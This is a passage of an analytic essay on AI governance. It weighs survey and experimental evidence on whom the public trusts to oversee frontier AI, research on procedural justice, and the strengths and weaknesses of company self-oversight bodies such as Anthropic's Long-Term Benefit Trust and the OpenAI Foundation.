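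Independent experts probably are popular, since Fathom (2025) also found that Americans across party lines trust them to create guardrails for AI, while trust in government and in industry had stalled. The kind of institution people have in mind is much less clear. Taken literally, experts outside both government and industry would be third-party evaluators such as METR, which can't regulate anyone. Navigator's respondents may only have wanted an overseer that is knowledgeable and has nothing to gain. A well-designed public agency could have both qualities, and would employ experts.

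Navigator's 48 to 33 result is weak evidence that Americans prefer an evaluator to a regulator. The word "federal" may by itself have lost the agency some support, since Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 67 per cent of Americans had little or no confidence in their government to regulate AI effectively. The comparison with the FDA also makes the option ambiguous. The FDA has deep technical expertise, but it isn't clearly independent, because it is part of a government department and the president can dismiss its head.

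Many people have no opinion on who should be in charge, and some polls don't show this. In February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked 1,330 American adults whether the federal government or the states should take the lead on regulating AI. In its report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 52 per cent chose the federal government, 15 per cent chose the states and 33 per cent were not sure. In the same survey, only 1 per cent were unsure whether the government had done too little or too much to regulate AI, and 65 per cent thought it had done too little. Part of the contrast may come from how prominently each question offered "not sure" as an answer. Still, Americans seem much surer that they want more regulation than they are about who should provide it.

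Verasight's April results included no undecided group. If a third of those voters had no settled view, they had to pick an answer anyway, and "the companies developing the technology" is an obvious answer to a question about who is responsible for a product. Some of the 43 per cent may therefore have been guessing.

None of these polls reports a figure for a citizens' assembly, so they don't show whether the public would welcome or reject one.

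### An experiment in seven countries

A conjoint experiment avoids some of these problems. Researchers show people pairs of complete proposals whose features vary at random and ask which they prefer. They then use thousands of these choices to work out how much each feature matters. Respondents can't say yes to everything, and they may have to give up a feature they like to get one they like more.

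Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran an experiment of this kind in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each proposal for regulating AI had three features:

- its purpose, which was to strengthen either people's safety against AI harms or technological innovation in AI
- who would develop the regulation, either government authorities or technology firms
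- whether it would regulate AI at the national or the international level

One pair might consist of national safety rules developed by technology firms and international innovation rules developed by governments. Each person judged nine pairs, three each on AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. Before each set of three, a short introduction described the benefits and risks of AI in that field.

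A proposal's purpose had the largest effect on people's choices. People chose proposals aimed at safety about 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation. They also preferred governments to firms and international to national regulation, but by only about 3 points each.

These gaps understate people's preferences between proposals that differed. Both proposals in a pair often had the same purpose, so purpose could not influence the choice. Three features with two options each give eight possible proposals, and the survey software never paired a proposal with its exact copy. A safety proposal therefore faced one of seven others, three of which also aimed at safety, so the purposes matched in about 43 per cent of pairs.

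Lundgren and Tallberg don't publish the result for pairs that set a safety proposal against an innovation proposal, but one can derive it from their figures. Of every 100 safety proposals, about 56 won. About 43 of the 100 faced another safety proposal, and on average half of those, or about 21, won. That leaves about 35 wins among the 57 that faced an innovation proposal. So when people had to choose between the two purposes, roughly 61 per cent chose safety. The same calculation gives roughly 53 per cent for governments over firms, and 53 per cent for international over national regulation.

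A 61 to 39 split is a clear majority, but a 53 to 47 split is close to even. Whichever proposal appeared first on the screen won 55.8 per cent of the time, so a proposal gained more from being shown first than from having a government behind it. The random order cancels this bias out of the averages, but the bias suggests that many people had no strong feelings about who should write the rules. The preference for governments was also 3 to 4 points stronger in the second and third fields that a respondent considered than in the first, which implies that people started with almost no preference between governments and firms and developed one as they went along.

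People seem willing to accept a less popular rule-maker for the sake of safety. On the published estimates, they would choose a national safety scheme developed by technology firms in about 53 per cent of the comparisons that included it, and an international innovation scheme developed by governments in about 47 per cent. A regulator that the public sees as promoting the AI industry may therefore get little credit for being a public body.

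The experiment also shows how much support a poll can create by asking about one proposal at a time. As well as choosing between proposals, people rated each one from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). The least popular combination was regulation to promote innovation, developed by firms at the national level. By the same estimates, its average rating was about 4.5, still above the neutral midpoint of 4. A pollster who had asked only about that combination could have reported that the public leaned in favour of it.

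### Where countries differ

The results behind these averages differ greatly between countries. This table gives the gaps in percentage points, before the adjustment for matching pairs. "Unclear" marks a gap too small to distinguish confidently from chance.

| Country | Safety over innovation | Governments or firms | International or national |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 9 | Firms by 3 | International by 5 |
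| China | Unclear | Governments by 10 | National by 4 |
| Germany | 21 | Governments by 6 | International by 4 |
| India | Unclear | Unclear | International by 5 |
| South Africa | 14 | Unclear | International by 7 |
| United Kingdom | 22 | Governments by 5 | International by 3 |
| United States | 17 | Governments by 3 | Unclear |

Brazilians leaned slightly towards the firms, Chinese respondents wanted national rules, and Americans were undecided between national and international ones. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in countries with weaker regulators are more open to private rules, and that people in the two leading AI powers have less to gain from sharing authority. Both explanations are plausible, but seven countries are too few to test them. The pattern is awkward for an international overseer because most frontier developers have their headquarters in the United States and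 China, where the public does not favour international rules over national ones.

Respondents with high education, high income and a professional or managerial job cared less about safety than people with none of these advantages, and more about having governments write the rules, with a difference of between 8 and 9 points on each. Officials and experts who design AI regulators mostly belong to the more advantaged group, so they may overestimate how much the wider public cares about who is in charge.

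Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that the American approach, which relies on firms, innovation and national rules, is badly out of line with public opinion, even in the United States. Their evidence strongly supports this conclusion about the purpose of oversight, but only weakly about the role of firms. Even the finding about purpose depends on which options people are given. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a survey by the polling company Ipsos and Google in which 58 per cent of people across 21 countries thought it more important to advance science, medicine and other fields through AI innovation, while 41 per cent chose protecting affected industries through regulation. Germans, who were among the keenest on safety in the experiment, sided with innovation in that survey, while Indians, who had no clear preference in the experiment, sided with regulation. The survey offered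 different options from the experiment, and protecting industries is a much less attractive purpose than protecting people from harm, while medical advances are more attractive than "technological innovation".

The experiment has three further limits as evidence about frontier AI. "Government authorities" could mean a minister's department or an independent agency, and respondents could not choose a third-party evaluator or a citizens' assembly. They were asked who should develop regulation, so their answers don't show whom they would trust to test a model or decide on its release. The experiment also covered specific uses of AI in work, policing and war, whereas frontier oversight is mostly about what a model can do before anyone has put it to a particular use.

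Preferences varied somewhat by field. On AI in the workplace, people were indifferent between governments and firms, but they preferred governments by about 5 points in policing and 3 in warfare. Their preference for international rules was strongest in warfare, at 5 points. A model that could help someone attack a power grid or build a biological weapon is more like a weapon than like office software. The public might therefore want governments and international bodies to play a somewhat larger role in frontier oversight than the overall averages suggest, but nobody has tested this experimentally.

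### Trust in one's own government

People may prefer that their government oversee AI but have little trust in it. Between 21 March and 4 April 2025, Ipsos asked 23,216 adults in 30 countries whether they trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly. Stanford HAI reports that an average of 54 per cent did. Trust was highest in Singapore (81 per cent) and Indonesia (76 per cent) and lowest in the United States (31 per cent). In Britain, it was 39 per cent.

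These figures are also sensitive to wording, or perhaps to how pollsters find their respondents. In the same spring, Pew asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted their own *country* to regulate AI *effectively*. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* reports a median of 55 per cent, almost the same as in the other survey. But the results for individual countries differed widely. American trust was 44 per cent instead of 31, and Indian trust was 89 per cent instead of 65. People may feel more warmly towards their country than towards the government of the day. Both surveys show that Americans are less trusting than Indians, but they don't establish what share of either public trusts its government on AI.

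Lundgren and Tallberg found that, within countries, people with more confidence in their government preferred government regulation more strongly. This pattern does not hold between countries. Among the publics covered by both the Ipsos survey and the experiment, Americans and Britons trusted their governments least, yet they preferred that governments rather than firms write the rules. Brazilians, South Africans and Indians trusted their governments more, yet Brazilians leaned towards firms and the other two had no clear preference.

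A likely explanation is that people compare the available overseers with each other rather than with an ideal one. Across the seven countries, people generally had more confidence in technology companies than in government, especially in India and South Africa. Some Indians may therefore trust companies even more than a government they also trust. Some Americans may prefer the government to the companies despite thinking poorly of it, which would also explain how the federal government could win the final say in June 2026 even though most Americans did not call it the better judge of safety.

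## Why people accept decisions they dislike: fair process against welcome result

About half of Americans said in June 2026 that their government should have the final say in a dispute over AI safety, but they might feel differently once it had blocked a model they wanted to use. According to the psychological theory of procedural justice, people will accept a decision that goes against them if the authority making it treats them fairly. The theory's best-known advocate is the American psychologist Tom Tyler, who published *Why People Obey the Law* in 1990. If the theory is right, a well-run AI regulator could refuse popular models and keep the public's consent. Experiments support part of it, but they also find that people's willingness to accept a decision depends more on whether it went their way, which researchers call outcome favourability, than on how fairly they were treated.

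### How fairness is supposed to work

The theory holds that people judge an authority by its conduct as well as its decisions. They want a voice, meaning a chance to put their side before the authority decides. They want neutrality, with officials applying the same rules to everyone and relying on the facts. They also want to be treated with respect and to believe that officials have good motives. An AI agency would do well by these standards if it heard from users before rejecting a model, put every developer through the same tests, answered complaints politely and was visibly trying to protect the public.

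In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) summarise the theory that fair treatment makes people see an authority as legitimate, which makes them comply and cooperate. They add that Tyler himself saw a limit to this, because for a plurality of people legitimacy means getting the outcome they wanted.

The theory is useful advice for a regulator only if better procedures make people think the process was fairer, and people who think the process was fairer are more willing to accept the decision. Both effects have to be strong, because they multiply. Suppose a better procedure raises perceived fairness by 20 points on a 100-point scale, and each of those points raises acceptance by half a point. The better procedure then raises acceptance by only 10 points.

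A welcome result can raise acceptance directly, and it can also raise it indirectly by making the process look fairer to winners than to losers. Suppose a better procedure raises perceived fairness by 20 points, which in turn raises acceptance by 10 points. If winning raises perceived fairness by the same amount and also adds 10 points of acceptance directly, it raises acceptance by 20 points in all, twice as much as the better procedure. These numbers are invented, but the two-to-one ratio is realistic.

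Much of the classic research is about officials dealing with one person at a time, as when an authority refuses someone a building permit. People may react differently to a decision that affects everybody at once, such as a tax rise. Blocking an AI model has elements of both, since the developer is an applicant with a case to argue, while millions of users just learn that they can't have the product.

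### The Swedish experiments

The Swedish political scientist Peter Esaiasson and colleagues (2019) ran 27 experiments to test whether the way a decision is made affects how fair people think the process is, and whether that in turn affects their acceptance of the decision. In 18 of the experiments, participants read about an imaginary decision, such as whether to ban religious symbols in local schools. They first said what they wanted, then learned what the decision was and who had made it, for example local politicians, expert administrators or citizens voting in a referendum. The researchers varied both the decision and the decision-maker at random.

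The other nine experiments used real money. School classes received the equivalent of about $290 on average and had to choose between giving it to Doctors Without Borders and spending it on a party. The researchers randomly assigned each class a way of deciding. Afterwards they asked the pupils how fair the process had been and how willing they were to accept and comply with the decision.

Getting the result they wanted raised people's acceptance of a decision about twice as much as the procedure did, even though the procedure was a direct vote by those affected, the most effective one a democracy has. Whether experts or elected politicians made the decision rarely affected acceptance. Someone who has just lost access to an AI model may therefore not care much whether an independent agency or a minister made the decision, though people designing AI oversight argue at length about that choice.

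The results also explain why ordinary surveys seem to support procedural justice so strongly. In all 27 experiments, people who thought the process was fair were more willing to accept the decision. But in 25 of them, winners thought the process was fairer than losers did, so part of the apparent effect of fairness was due to winning. The procedure itself reliably affected perceived fairness in 19 of the 27.

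Most participants were Swedish pupils aged 16 to 19, a weak basis for a general claim about citizens. The researchers therefore ran another experiment with 1,001 randomly selected Swedish adults. It asked about whether municipalities should ban begging, then a heated national issue. The result again had a large effect on acceptance. The effect of holding a referendum instead of leaving the decision to the council was too small to distinguish from chance.

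But nearly all the procedures in these experiments were respectable, and no participant learned that an official had taken a bribe. The experiments suggest that an already fair authority gains little acceptance by becoming fairer, which is compatible with Schmidt's view that corruption or bias can ruin an institution. Esaiasson and colleagues also allow that fair procedures may build trust over many decisions, even if they do little to reconcile people to a particular one.

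### Do losers benefit from having a say?

Werner and Marien (2020), in *Process vs. Outcome?*, reached a more hopeful conclusion, partly from the same data. In all twelve experiments they analysed, people thought a participatory process was fairer than a decision by representatives, even when the outcome was unfavourable. The experiments included 5,352 people. Nine were from the Swedish group, and three were Werner and Marien's own, from the Netherlands. In the Dutch experiments, participants watched a short cartoon about a local decision, such as whether to open a reception centre for 150 Syrian refugees. The council either made the decision itself or followed the majority view of 40 residents chosen by lot.

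The appendix to *Process vs. Outcome?* reports the effect size for each experiment. On a simple average across the experiments, a participatory process raised perceived fairness by about 1 point on a seven-point scale, nearly as much as winning, which raised it by about 1.2 points.

Werner and Marien argue that losers under a participatory process should be compared with losers under the usual arrangements, rather than with winners. By that standard participation clearly helps. In most of the experiments, it raised winners' and losers' ratings by similar amounts, which left the gap between them in place.

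The experiment on begging shows how both teams can be right. A referendum raised perceived fairness by about 1.2 points among losers, the group that matters most to the theory, and by 0.4 among winners. Yet it hardly changed people's willingness to accept the decision. It seems that many people can consider a vote fair without becoming more willing to accept the result. Studies that measure only perceived fairness will therefore overstate how much procedures help an agency that needs people to accept a refusal.

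Two of the Dutch experiments also suggest that procedure may matter less when something is being taken away. In both, a municipality had to choose between police officers and social workers for schoolchildren. Participation raised perceived fairness by about 1.4 points when the municipality had money to hire more of one or the other, but by only 0.4 when it had to cut one. The comparison is rough because the fairness questions differed slightly. But refusing to license an AI model looks more like a cut than a new service, especially if people are already using the model.

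### Results people want and results that are good

People can think a result is good even if they didn't want it. Someone who opposes a new railway, for example, might still recognise that the engineers built it on time. Strebel, Kübler and Marcinkowski (2019) studied this kind of competence in *The importance of input and output legitimacy in democratic governance*. They asked 5,000 people in eight metropolitan areas of France, Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom to choose between imaginary commissions that would plan a new underground line, and told them to choose regardless of whether they wanted the line.

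The commissions varied in five ways:

- whether the members were directly elected, sent by local authorities or independent experts
- whether all documents and negotiations were public, or only the final decisions
- how far the project went over budget
- whether the commission decided by majority or unanimously
- whether local authorities had to approve its decisions

How far a commission overspent had the largest effect on whether people chose it. In their own summary, *Why it's not just about the outcome* (2018), Strebel and colleagues report that people were almost 20 percentage points more likely to choose a commission that overspent by 0–10 per cent than one that overspent by 20–30 per cent. The other features had smaller effects, but people preferred elected members to independent experts, and commissions that worked openly to ones that worked in secret.

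Strebel and colleagues tested the "stealth democracy" thesis of the American political scientists John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse, who argue that most people are happy to ignore how government works until it fails them. In the experiment, people cared about elections and openness whether a commission was spending well or badly, which counts against the thesis. They cared somewhat more about who sat on the commission when it could act without anyone else's approval, so an AI body with binding powers should expect closer scrutiny of its members than one that only advises ministers.

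People can easily compare budgets, but they would struggle to judge an AI regulator's results. They may therefore pay more attention to who sits on the regulator, how openly it works, and particular rulings that make them angry.

### Four ways to take down a Facebook post

Pan and colleagues came closest to testing rival overseers, though they studied social media rather than AI. Large platforms have to remove some posts, and whoever decides which ones will annoy people. The researchers compared the company's paid contractors, an algorithm, a panel of six experts and a "digital jury" of six randomly chosen Facebook users who had received some training. They expected the jury to come out best because it was democratic and independent of the company.

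The participants were 93 American Facebook users recruited through Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each saw four of nine posts that had sharply divided an earlier group of users. The posts raised questions of hate speech, misinformation or incitement to violence. Participants said whether each post should stay up, and were then told what had happened to it and who had decided. The outcome and the decision-maker were chosen at random, and participants learned only at the end that the decisions were fictional.

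They then rated the decider on five statements, such as whether it could be trusted and whether it should make these decisions. Together the ratings gave a legitimacy score with a range of 20 points. At the end, participants said which decider they considered most trustworthy and which most impartial.

| Decider | Legitimacy score, compared with the average of the four | Named most trustworthy | Named most impartial |
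|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | +1.1 | 41% | 28% |
| Paid contractor | +0.1 | 14% | 9% |
| Jury of users | −0.6 | 28% | 18% |
| Algorithm | −0.7 | 30% | 51% |

The expert panel scored reliably higher than the jury and the algorithm. People liked its members' training but seemed to care much less about its independence. Only 8 per cent of those who named the panel as most impartial gave independence as a reason. Many distrusted the jury because they expected ordinary users to impose their own opinions. But all four bodies were enforcing existing rules, so citizens who help to write the rules may not score as poorly as the jury did.

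Agreement with the decision had a much larger effect than who made it. The score differed by about 7.4 points between people who strongly disagreed with a decision and people who strongly agreed. This was four times the largest gap between any two deciders. Each step on the five-step agreement scale changed the score by about 1.9 points, slightly more than the difference between the expert panel and the algorithm.

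That four-to-one ratio probably overstates how much agreement mattered relative to the choice of decider. One of the five statements was about satisfaction with how the decider had handled the case, which is close to agreement with the decision itself. Pan and colleagues also report results for each statement separately. The statement closest to perceived legitimacy as defined here was that the decider should have the authority to make these decisions. On that statement, full agreement with the decision raised ratings by about 1.3 points on a five-point scale, and the expert panel scored about half a point higher than the jury and the algorithm. Agreement still mattered two to three times as much as the choice of decider, much the same as in Sweden.

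The researchers also found no sign that people deferred to experts when they disliked the decision. If they had, disagreement should have lowered the expert panel's rating less than it lowered the others'. The panel only started from a slightly higher rating. On these estimates, someone who strongly disagreed with an expert panel's decision would rate the panel more than 5 points below an algorithm whose decision they strongly supported.

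With only 93 participants, the experiment could miss moderate differences. For instance, it could not reliably distinguish the expert panel from the paid contractors, the comparison closest to outside experts versus an AI company's own staff. The descriptions of the deciders were also only a few lines long, and the posts were contentious. Reputation might have a bigger effect, and disagreement a smaller one, when an institution with a long public record rules on something less inflammatory.

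### Recent experiments with AI

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done the same for AI safety, by comparing rival overseers that approve or block a model people want or fear. Two recent experiments are relevant, although both treat AI as a tool of government rather than the thing being overseen.

Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, studied what political scientists call losers' consent. They asked 181 Americans to vote on three proposals about work, including a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour, and arranged for every participant to lose every time. Some could first explore a display of other people's positions and hear recordings of their experiences. Among people who had not been interviewed beforehand, the display raised trust in the process by 0.71 standard deviations, a large effect. Here too, the effect on willingness to abide by the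 decision was smaller, at 0.34 standard deviations, and that estimate is less certain.

Some participants had also given a 45-minute interview to an AI interviewer about their lives and opinions. They felt more heard, as the theory predicts, but the display raised their trust by only about 0.18, much less than it did for the others. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people had invested more in the process and so took losing harder. That should worry anyone who plans to win over an AI model's users by consulting them at length and then refusing what they ask for. One participant admitted to judging the process by its result: "When it went my way... they must have listened." Since everybody lost, the experiment can't compare the display's effect with the effect of winning.

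*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) shows that support for government use of AI can shrink when people think about what could go wrong. Among participants who read about human officials doing government work, 45.4 per cent wanted to hand more tasks to AI. Among other participants, who read accounts that stressed a risk, such as citizens' difficulty in challenging or assessing an AI system's decisions, between 65.6 and 70.5 per cent wanted less AI.

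### What polls on AI overseers can't predict

Almost all polls on AI overseers are taken before any unwelcome ruling, and questions about blocking risky models tend to lead people to imagine a ruling they would like. If the choice of overseer matters at most half as much as the result, a clear majority in a poll is weak evidence that the public will back the overseer when it blocks something popular. It is even weaker evidence that people will obey, since none of these experiments checked whether participants did what they said they would.

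Lundgren and Tallberg argue that people are more likely to comply with regulation that matches their preferences. That may be true of general rules, but they did not show participants a ruling in their experiment. Someone can prefer safety to innovation and still be furious when a regulator withdraws the AI assistant she uses to run her business. Lundgren and Tallberg also expect preferences to change as people experience AI, much as opinion on nuclear power has shifted after dramatic events.

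An agency can't escape the problem by being lenient, because approving a model also leaves some people with a decision they dislike. If it licenses a system that many people think is reckless, those people may well outnumber the users who would be disappointed if it were blocked, at least in Britain, Germany and the United States.

An agency may find it easier to win acceptance for routine decisions. The experiments mostly used divisive subjects and asked people what they wanted before telling them the result. Few people will have any opinion on whether a particular model update should pass its biological tests, and those without a preferred result may well go by the agency's reputation for competence and fairness. Acceptance would be harder to win for the rare decision that millions of people notice.

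Some institutions keep their standing after decisions that many people dislike. Pan and colleagues mention research on *Bush v. Gore*, in which the US Supreme Court in effect settled the 2000 presidential election. Half the country was bound to be angry, but people complied quickly and the court's standing did not measurably fall. However, the court had built up goodwill over two centuries, while a new AI agency might face a similarly divisive decision within a year or two of opening.

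In research on how politicians respond to citizens, Esaiasson and colleagues found that listening to people and explaining a decision increased acceptance more than following majority opinion did, provided that people believed the politicians had paid attention. An AI agency can listen and explain without changing its rulings. But in the research, people who didn't get the decision they wanted were also the hardest to convince that anyone had listened.

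## Conflict of interest: oversight by the AI companies themselves

AI companies already make most of the decisions about whether frontier models are safe enough to release, so the case for self-governance is largely a case for leaving things as they are. It runs like this:

1. The companies know their models better than anyone else does.
2. They can act faster than any government.
3. They have strong reasons to be careful, because an accident would damage their reputation and bring lawsuits.
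4. They are therefore the best judges of whether a model is safe enough to release.

The conclusion also depends on the unstated premise that a risk acceptable to the company is acceptable to everyone else who would bear it.

### Knowledge and speed

AI companies know their models best. They have the training data, the unreleased versions and records of how each model behaved in testing, while outsiders usually see only what a company decides to show them. But the companies' knowledge has gaps. Researchers at Amazon, not Anthropic, found the way around Fable 5's safeguards that led to the June ban. Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that OpenAI brought in METR to investigate after the Hugging Face break-in.

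Knowing the most about a product doesn't give a company the right to approve it. Drug companies know their medicines better than the FDA does, but the FDA makes them hand over their trial data and then decides for itself. AI companies' knowledge of their own models is a good reason to let them do much of the testing, but a poor reason to let them choose the acceptable level of risk, because that choice depends on how much weight to give different people's safety.

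The second premise is true in an emergency. An executive can withdraw an AI model within hours, without waiting for a law or a hearing. But the company may still take a long time to decide to act. In *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, Egorov and Harstad (2017) built a mathematical model of how companies, activists and regulators respond to each other over time. They found that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also causes delays. Where no regulator is active, companies in the model restrain themselves to prevent or end a boycott. Boycotts put only weak pressure on frontier AI companies, because many of the people at risk from an AI model aren't customers.

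### Reputation and liability

Restaurants have to protect their reputations because diners who get food poisoning know where they ate. But if criminals use an AI model to attack a hospital's computers, the patients may never learn which model it was, and the developer's paying customers may have no complaints about it.

Liability is more promising, and in Britain it was the most popular of the four rules that YouGov offered for preventing AI break-ins. It works well for accidents that a company could afford to pay for, but badly for catastrophes, because a court can't take more than the company has. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion would earn an extra $5 billion by releasing a model now instead of testing it for another six months. Releasing it early carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of an accident costing $20 trillion, so the expected damage is $20 billion, four times the gain. But the company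 can lose at most $1 trillion, so its own expected loss is at most $1 billion. On these invented figures, the shareholders can expect to come out at least $4 billion ahead by taking a risk that is bad for everyone else.

Competition makes the problem worse. On 26 October 2026 Anthropic submitted its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which American companies file before selling shares to the public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but won't slow frontier development unless the whole industry does. He adds that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't use AI to speed up its own AI research. He thinks the filing plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

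A company that slowed down alone might lose the market to a less careful competitor. If so, even a company with excellent motives needs somebody else to restrain its rivals. The third premise therefore fails where it matters most, on very large risks in a competitive market, even if everyone is honest.

### What people distrust about the companies

The public judges the companies' motives much more harshly. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 74 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45 per cent who had none. Another 21 per cent had some trust, and 3 per cent had a lot. In the same poll, 86 per cent wanted to require AI developers to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9 per cent were opposed.

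Some Americans who trusted the leaders also wanted independent standards, so distrust can't be the only reason for the 86 per cent support. Even if all of the 14 per cent who opposed the standards or had no opinion were among the 24 per cent who trusted the leaders, at least 10 per cent of Americans, or about four in ten of those who trusted the leaders, must have wanted the standards too. Demand for outside oversight would probably persist even if the public trusted executives more.

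Americans who doubt the companies seem to doubt their intentions more than their competence. In June, Verasight found that only 9 per cent thought AI companies' proposals for regulation were genuinely meant to protect the public, while 43 per cent thought they were mainly meant to benefit the companies. Nearly half gave neither answer, but the 9 per cent figure suggests that companies get little credit for calling for regulation.

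Other polls also find wide distrust, though they measure slightly different things. *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a CNBC survey that asked more than 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted nine technology executives to act responsibly on AI. Microsoft's Satya Nadella was the most trusted, at 35 per cent. Sixty-nine per cent chose "don't trust" for Sam Altman of OpenAI, and 81 per cent did so for Alex Karp of the data company Palantir. Some respondents were surely judging the executives' politics or manner. Yet young voters were the group most inclined to make companies primarily responsible for safety in Verasight's April poll, which fits the earlier distinction between having a duty and having the authority to decide.

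Agsten and Bruine de Bruin (2026), in *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*, report a University of Southern California survey of 2,980 Americans in October. Seventy-one per cent did not trust big technology companies at all to act in society's best interest, compared with 59 per cent for the national government. But the question was about building data centres, where people worry about electricity bills and water, so it is only indirect evidence about safety. More telling, 73 per cent of people who use AI every day thought the government was doing too little to regulate it, nearly the same as the 76 per cent among all respondents.

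In Britain too, most people have a negative opinion of AI firms. But tobacco and gambling firms are far more unpopular, according to YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* The British don't yet regard AI as a disreputable industry, and AI companies may still have some reputation to lose.

### Boards that are supposed to say no

Several technology companies have tried to answer accusations of self-interest by giving power to people who don't profit from the business. Whether such an arrangement deserves trust depends on who chooses those people, which decisions they can block, and who can bypass them.

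Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh a public mission and the interests of people the company affects alongside shareholders' profits. It also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trustees hold a special class of shares that lets them elect a gradually increasing number of the company's directors. They can also remove those directors, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*.

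The trustees own no shares in the company that they could profit from, and they choose their own successors. In July 2026 they appointed Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve (Anthropic, 2026), and in October they added the Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs. Nobody outside the Trust chose either of them, and voters cannot remove them.

The blog post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) examines who controlled the company's board in early October. Ordinary shareholders had elected two of the seven directors, the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, who helped found the company. Investors with preferred shares had elected one. The Trust could elect four, a majority, but one of its seats was vacant. That left three directors on each side, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, breaks ties. So while the seat stayed empty, the Trust's directors could all have voted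 against management and lost. The agreement governing the Trust is not public, so outsiders can't check how easily shareholders could dissolve it.

The planned share sale would change the balance again. The seven co-founders would get 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters through a single special share, while the Trust would still elect most of the board (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together could overrule the Trust, and that it would run the company only once enough founders had left. He calls it a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expects the sale to put increasing pressure on the whole structure. The founders' special share might shield safety decisions from impatient investors,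 but it would do so by concentrating power in the people the Trust is supposed to check.

OpenAI's arrangement looks stronger in its formal powers. Since a restructuring in October 2025, a non-profit called the OpenAI Foundation has had the power to appoint and remove the directors of the company that builds the models. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also require safeguards and halt a release, a power that Anthropic's Trust lacks. But the Foundation's directors choose their own successors, and at the start all but one of them also sat on the company's board, so they were largely supervising themselves.

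The non-profit's experience in November 2023 shows that legal powers of this kind can be hard to use. Its board dismissed Altman, and nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave. Within five days he was back, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him were leaving the board. The company's rules gave the board the right to dismiss him, but it could not keep him out because the company was worth little without its staff.

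Meta's Oversight Board, which began work in 2020, has the most public record of the three. Meta pays for it through a separate trust and chose its first leaders, who then helped choose the other members. The board can overrule Meta on whether a particular post stays on Facebook, Instagram or Threads, and Meta has promised to comply unless that would break the law. Its recommendations on general policy are not binding, so when Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech in January 2025, the board could only criticise the haste afterwards. The board has no say over the release of Meta's AI models.

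| Body | Who chooses its members | What it can block | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The trustees themselves | No release directly; it elects and removes most directors | Founders and employees could overrule it after the share sale |
| OpenAI Foundation | Its own directors | A model's release, through its safety committee | Much the same people have sat on both boards |
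| Meta's Oversight Board | The board and its trustees, after Meta chose the first leaders | Meta's decisions on individual posts | No power over general policy or AI models |

These bodies have probably not done much to improve public opinion. Almost three years after Anthropic set up its Trust, a Verasight poll found that only 14 per cent of Americans, and 9 per cent of Republicans, trusted the company more than the government to judge the safety of AI models. However, most respondents had probably never heard of the Trust, so the poll doesn't show what they would think if they had.

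Pan and colleagues' Facebook experiment is a closer comparison, because it included a panel of six experts that resembled Meta's board. But people did not reliably see the panel as more legitimate than the company's own paid contractors, and they valued the experts' training more than their independence. Appointing a former central banker to its board might therefore improve a company's standing a little, whether or not he can block its decisions. Researchers could test this by telling a random half of their respondents about a company's board and its exact powers, then asking all of them whether the company has the right to decide on a release that it wants and they oppose.

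### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Self-governance depends on employees as well as boards. Directors meet occasionally and learn about most dangers from the staff, so the staff must be able to report bad news without losing their jobs.

In October 2026 OpenAI's handling of three safety researchers became a public test of company self-oversight. The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that the company had dismissed them. On 8 October the three, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, published a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two other internal bodies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). They denied mishandling sensitive information and said that communications about their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

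According to Chan's report for the Associated Press, Korbak said OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he communicated with METR, the evaluator the company had brought in after the Hugging Face break-in. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep advanced AI possible to monitor, and the letter stressed that he had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

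OpenAI responded on 9 October that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", but it gave no further details. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that it could not do its work without a high degree of trust.

Outsiders can't tell who is right. A company developing dangerous technology needs rules about secrets, and a careful one would dismiss a researcher who leaked, say, a method for defeating its safeguards. The three may have broken a rule, and their dismissal may also have frightened colleagues who hadn't. But OpenAI wrote the policies, ran the investigation, judged the result and decided how much to publish. An independent person with access to the messages could probably settle the question fairly quickly.

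The case weakens the first premise of the argument for self-governance. The company's staff hold its superior knowledge, and the public benefits from that knowledge only if staff can pass it on. A government inspector who upsets a company may face some unpleasantness, but the company can't dismiss her as it can its own employees.

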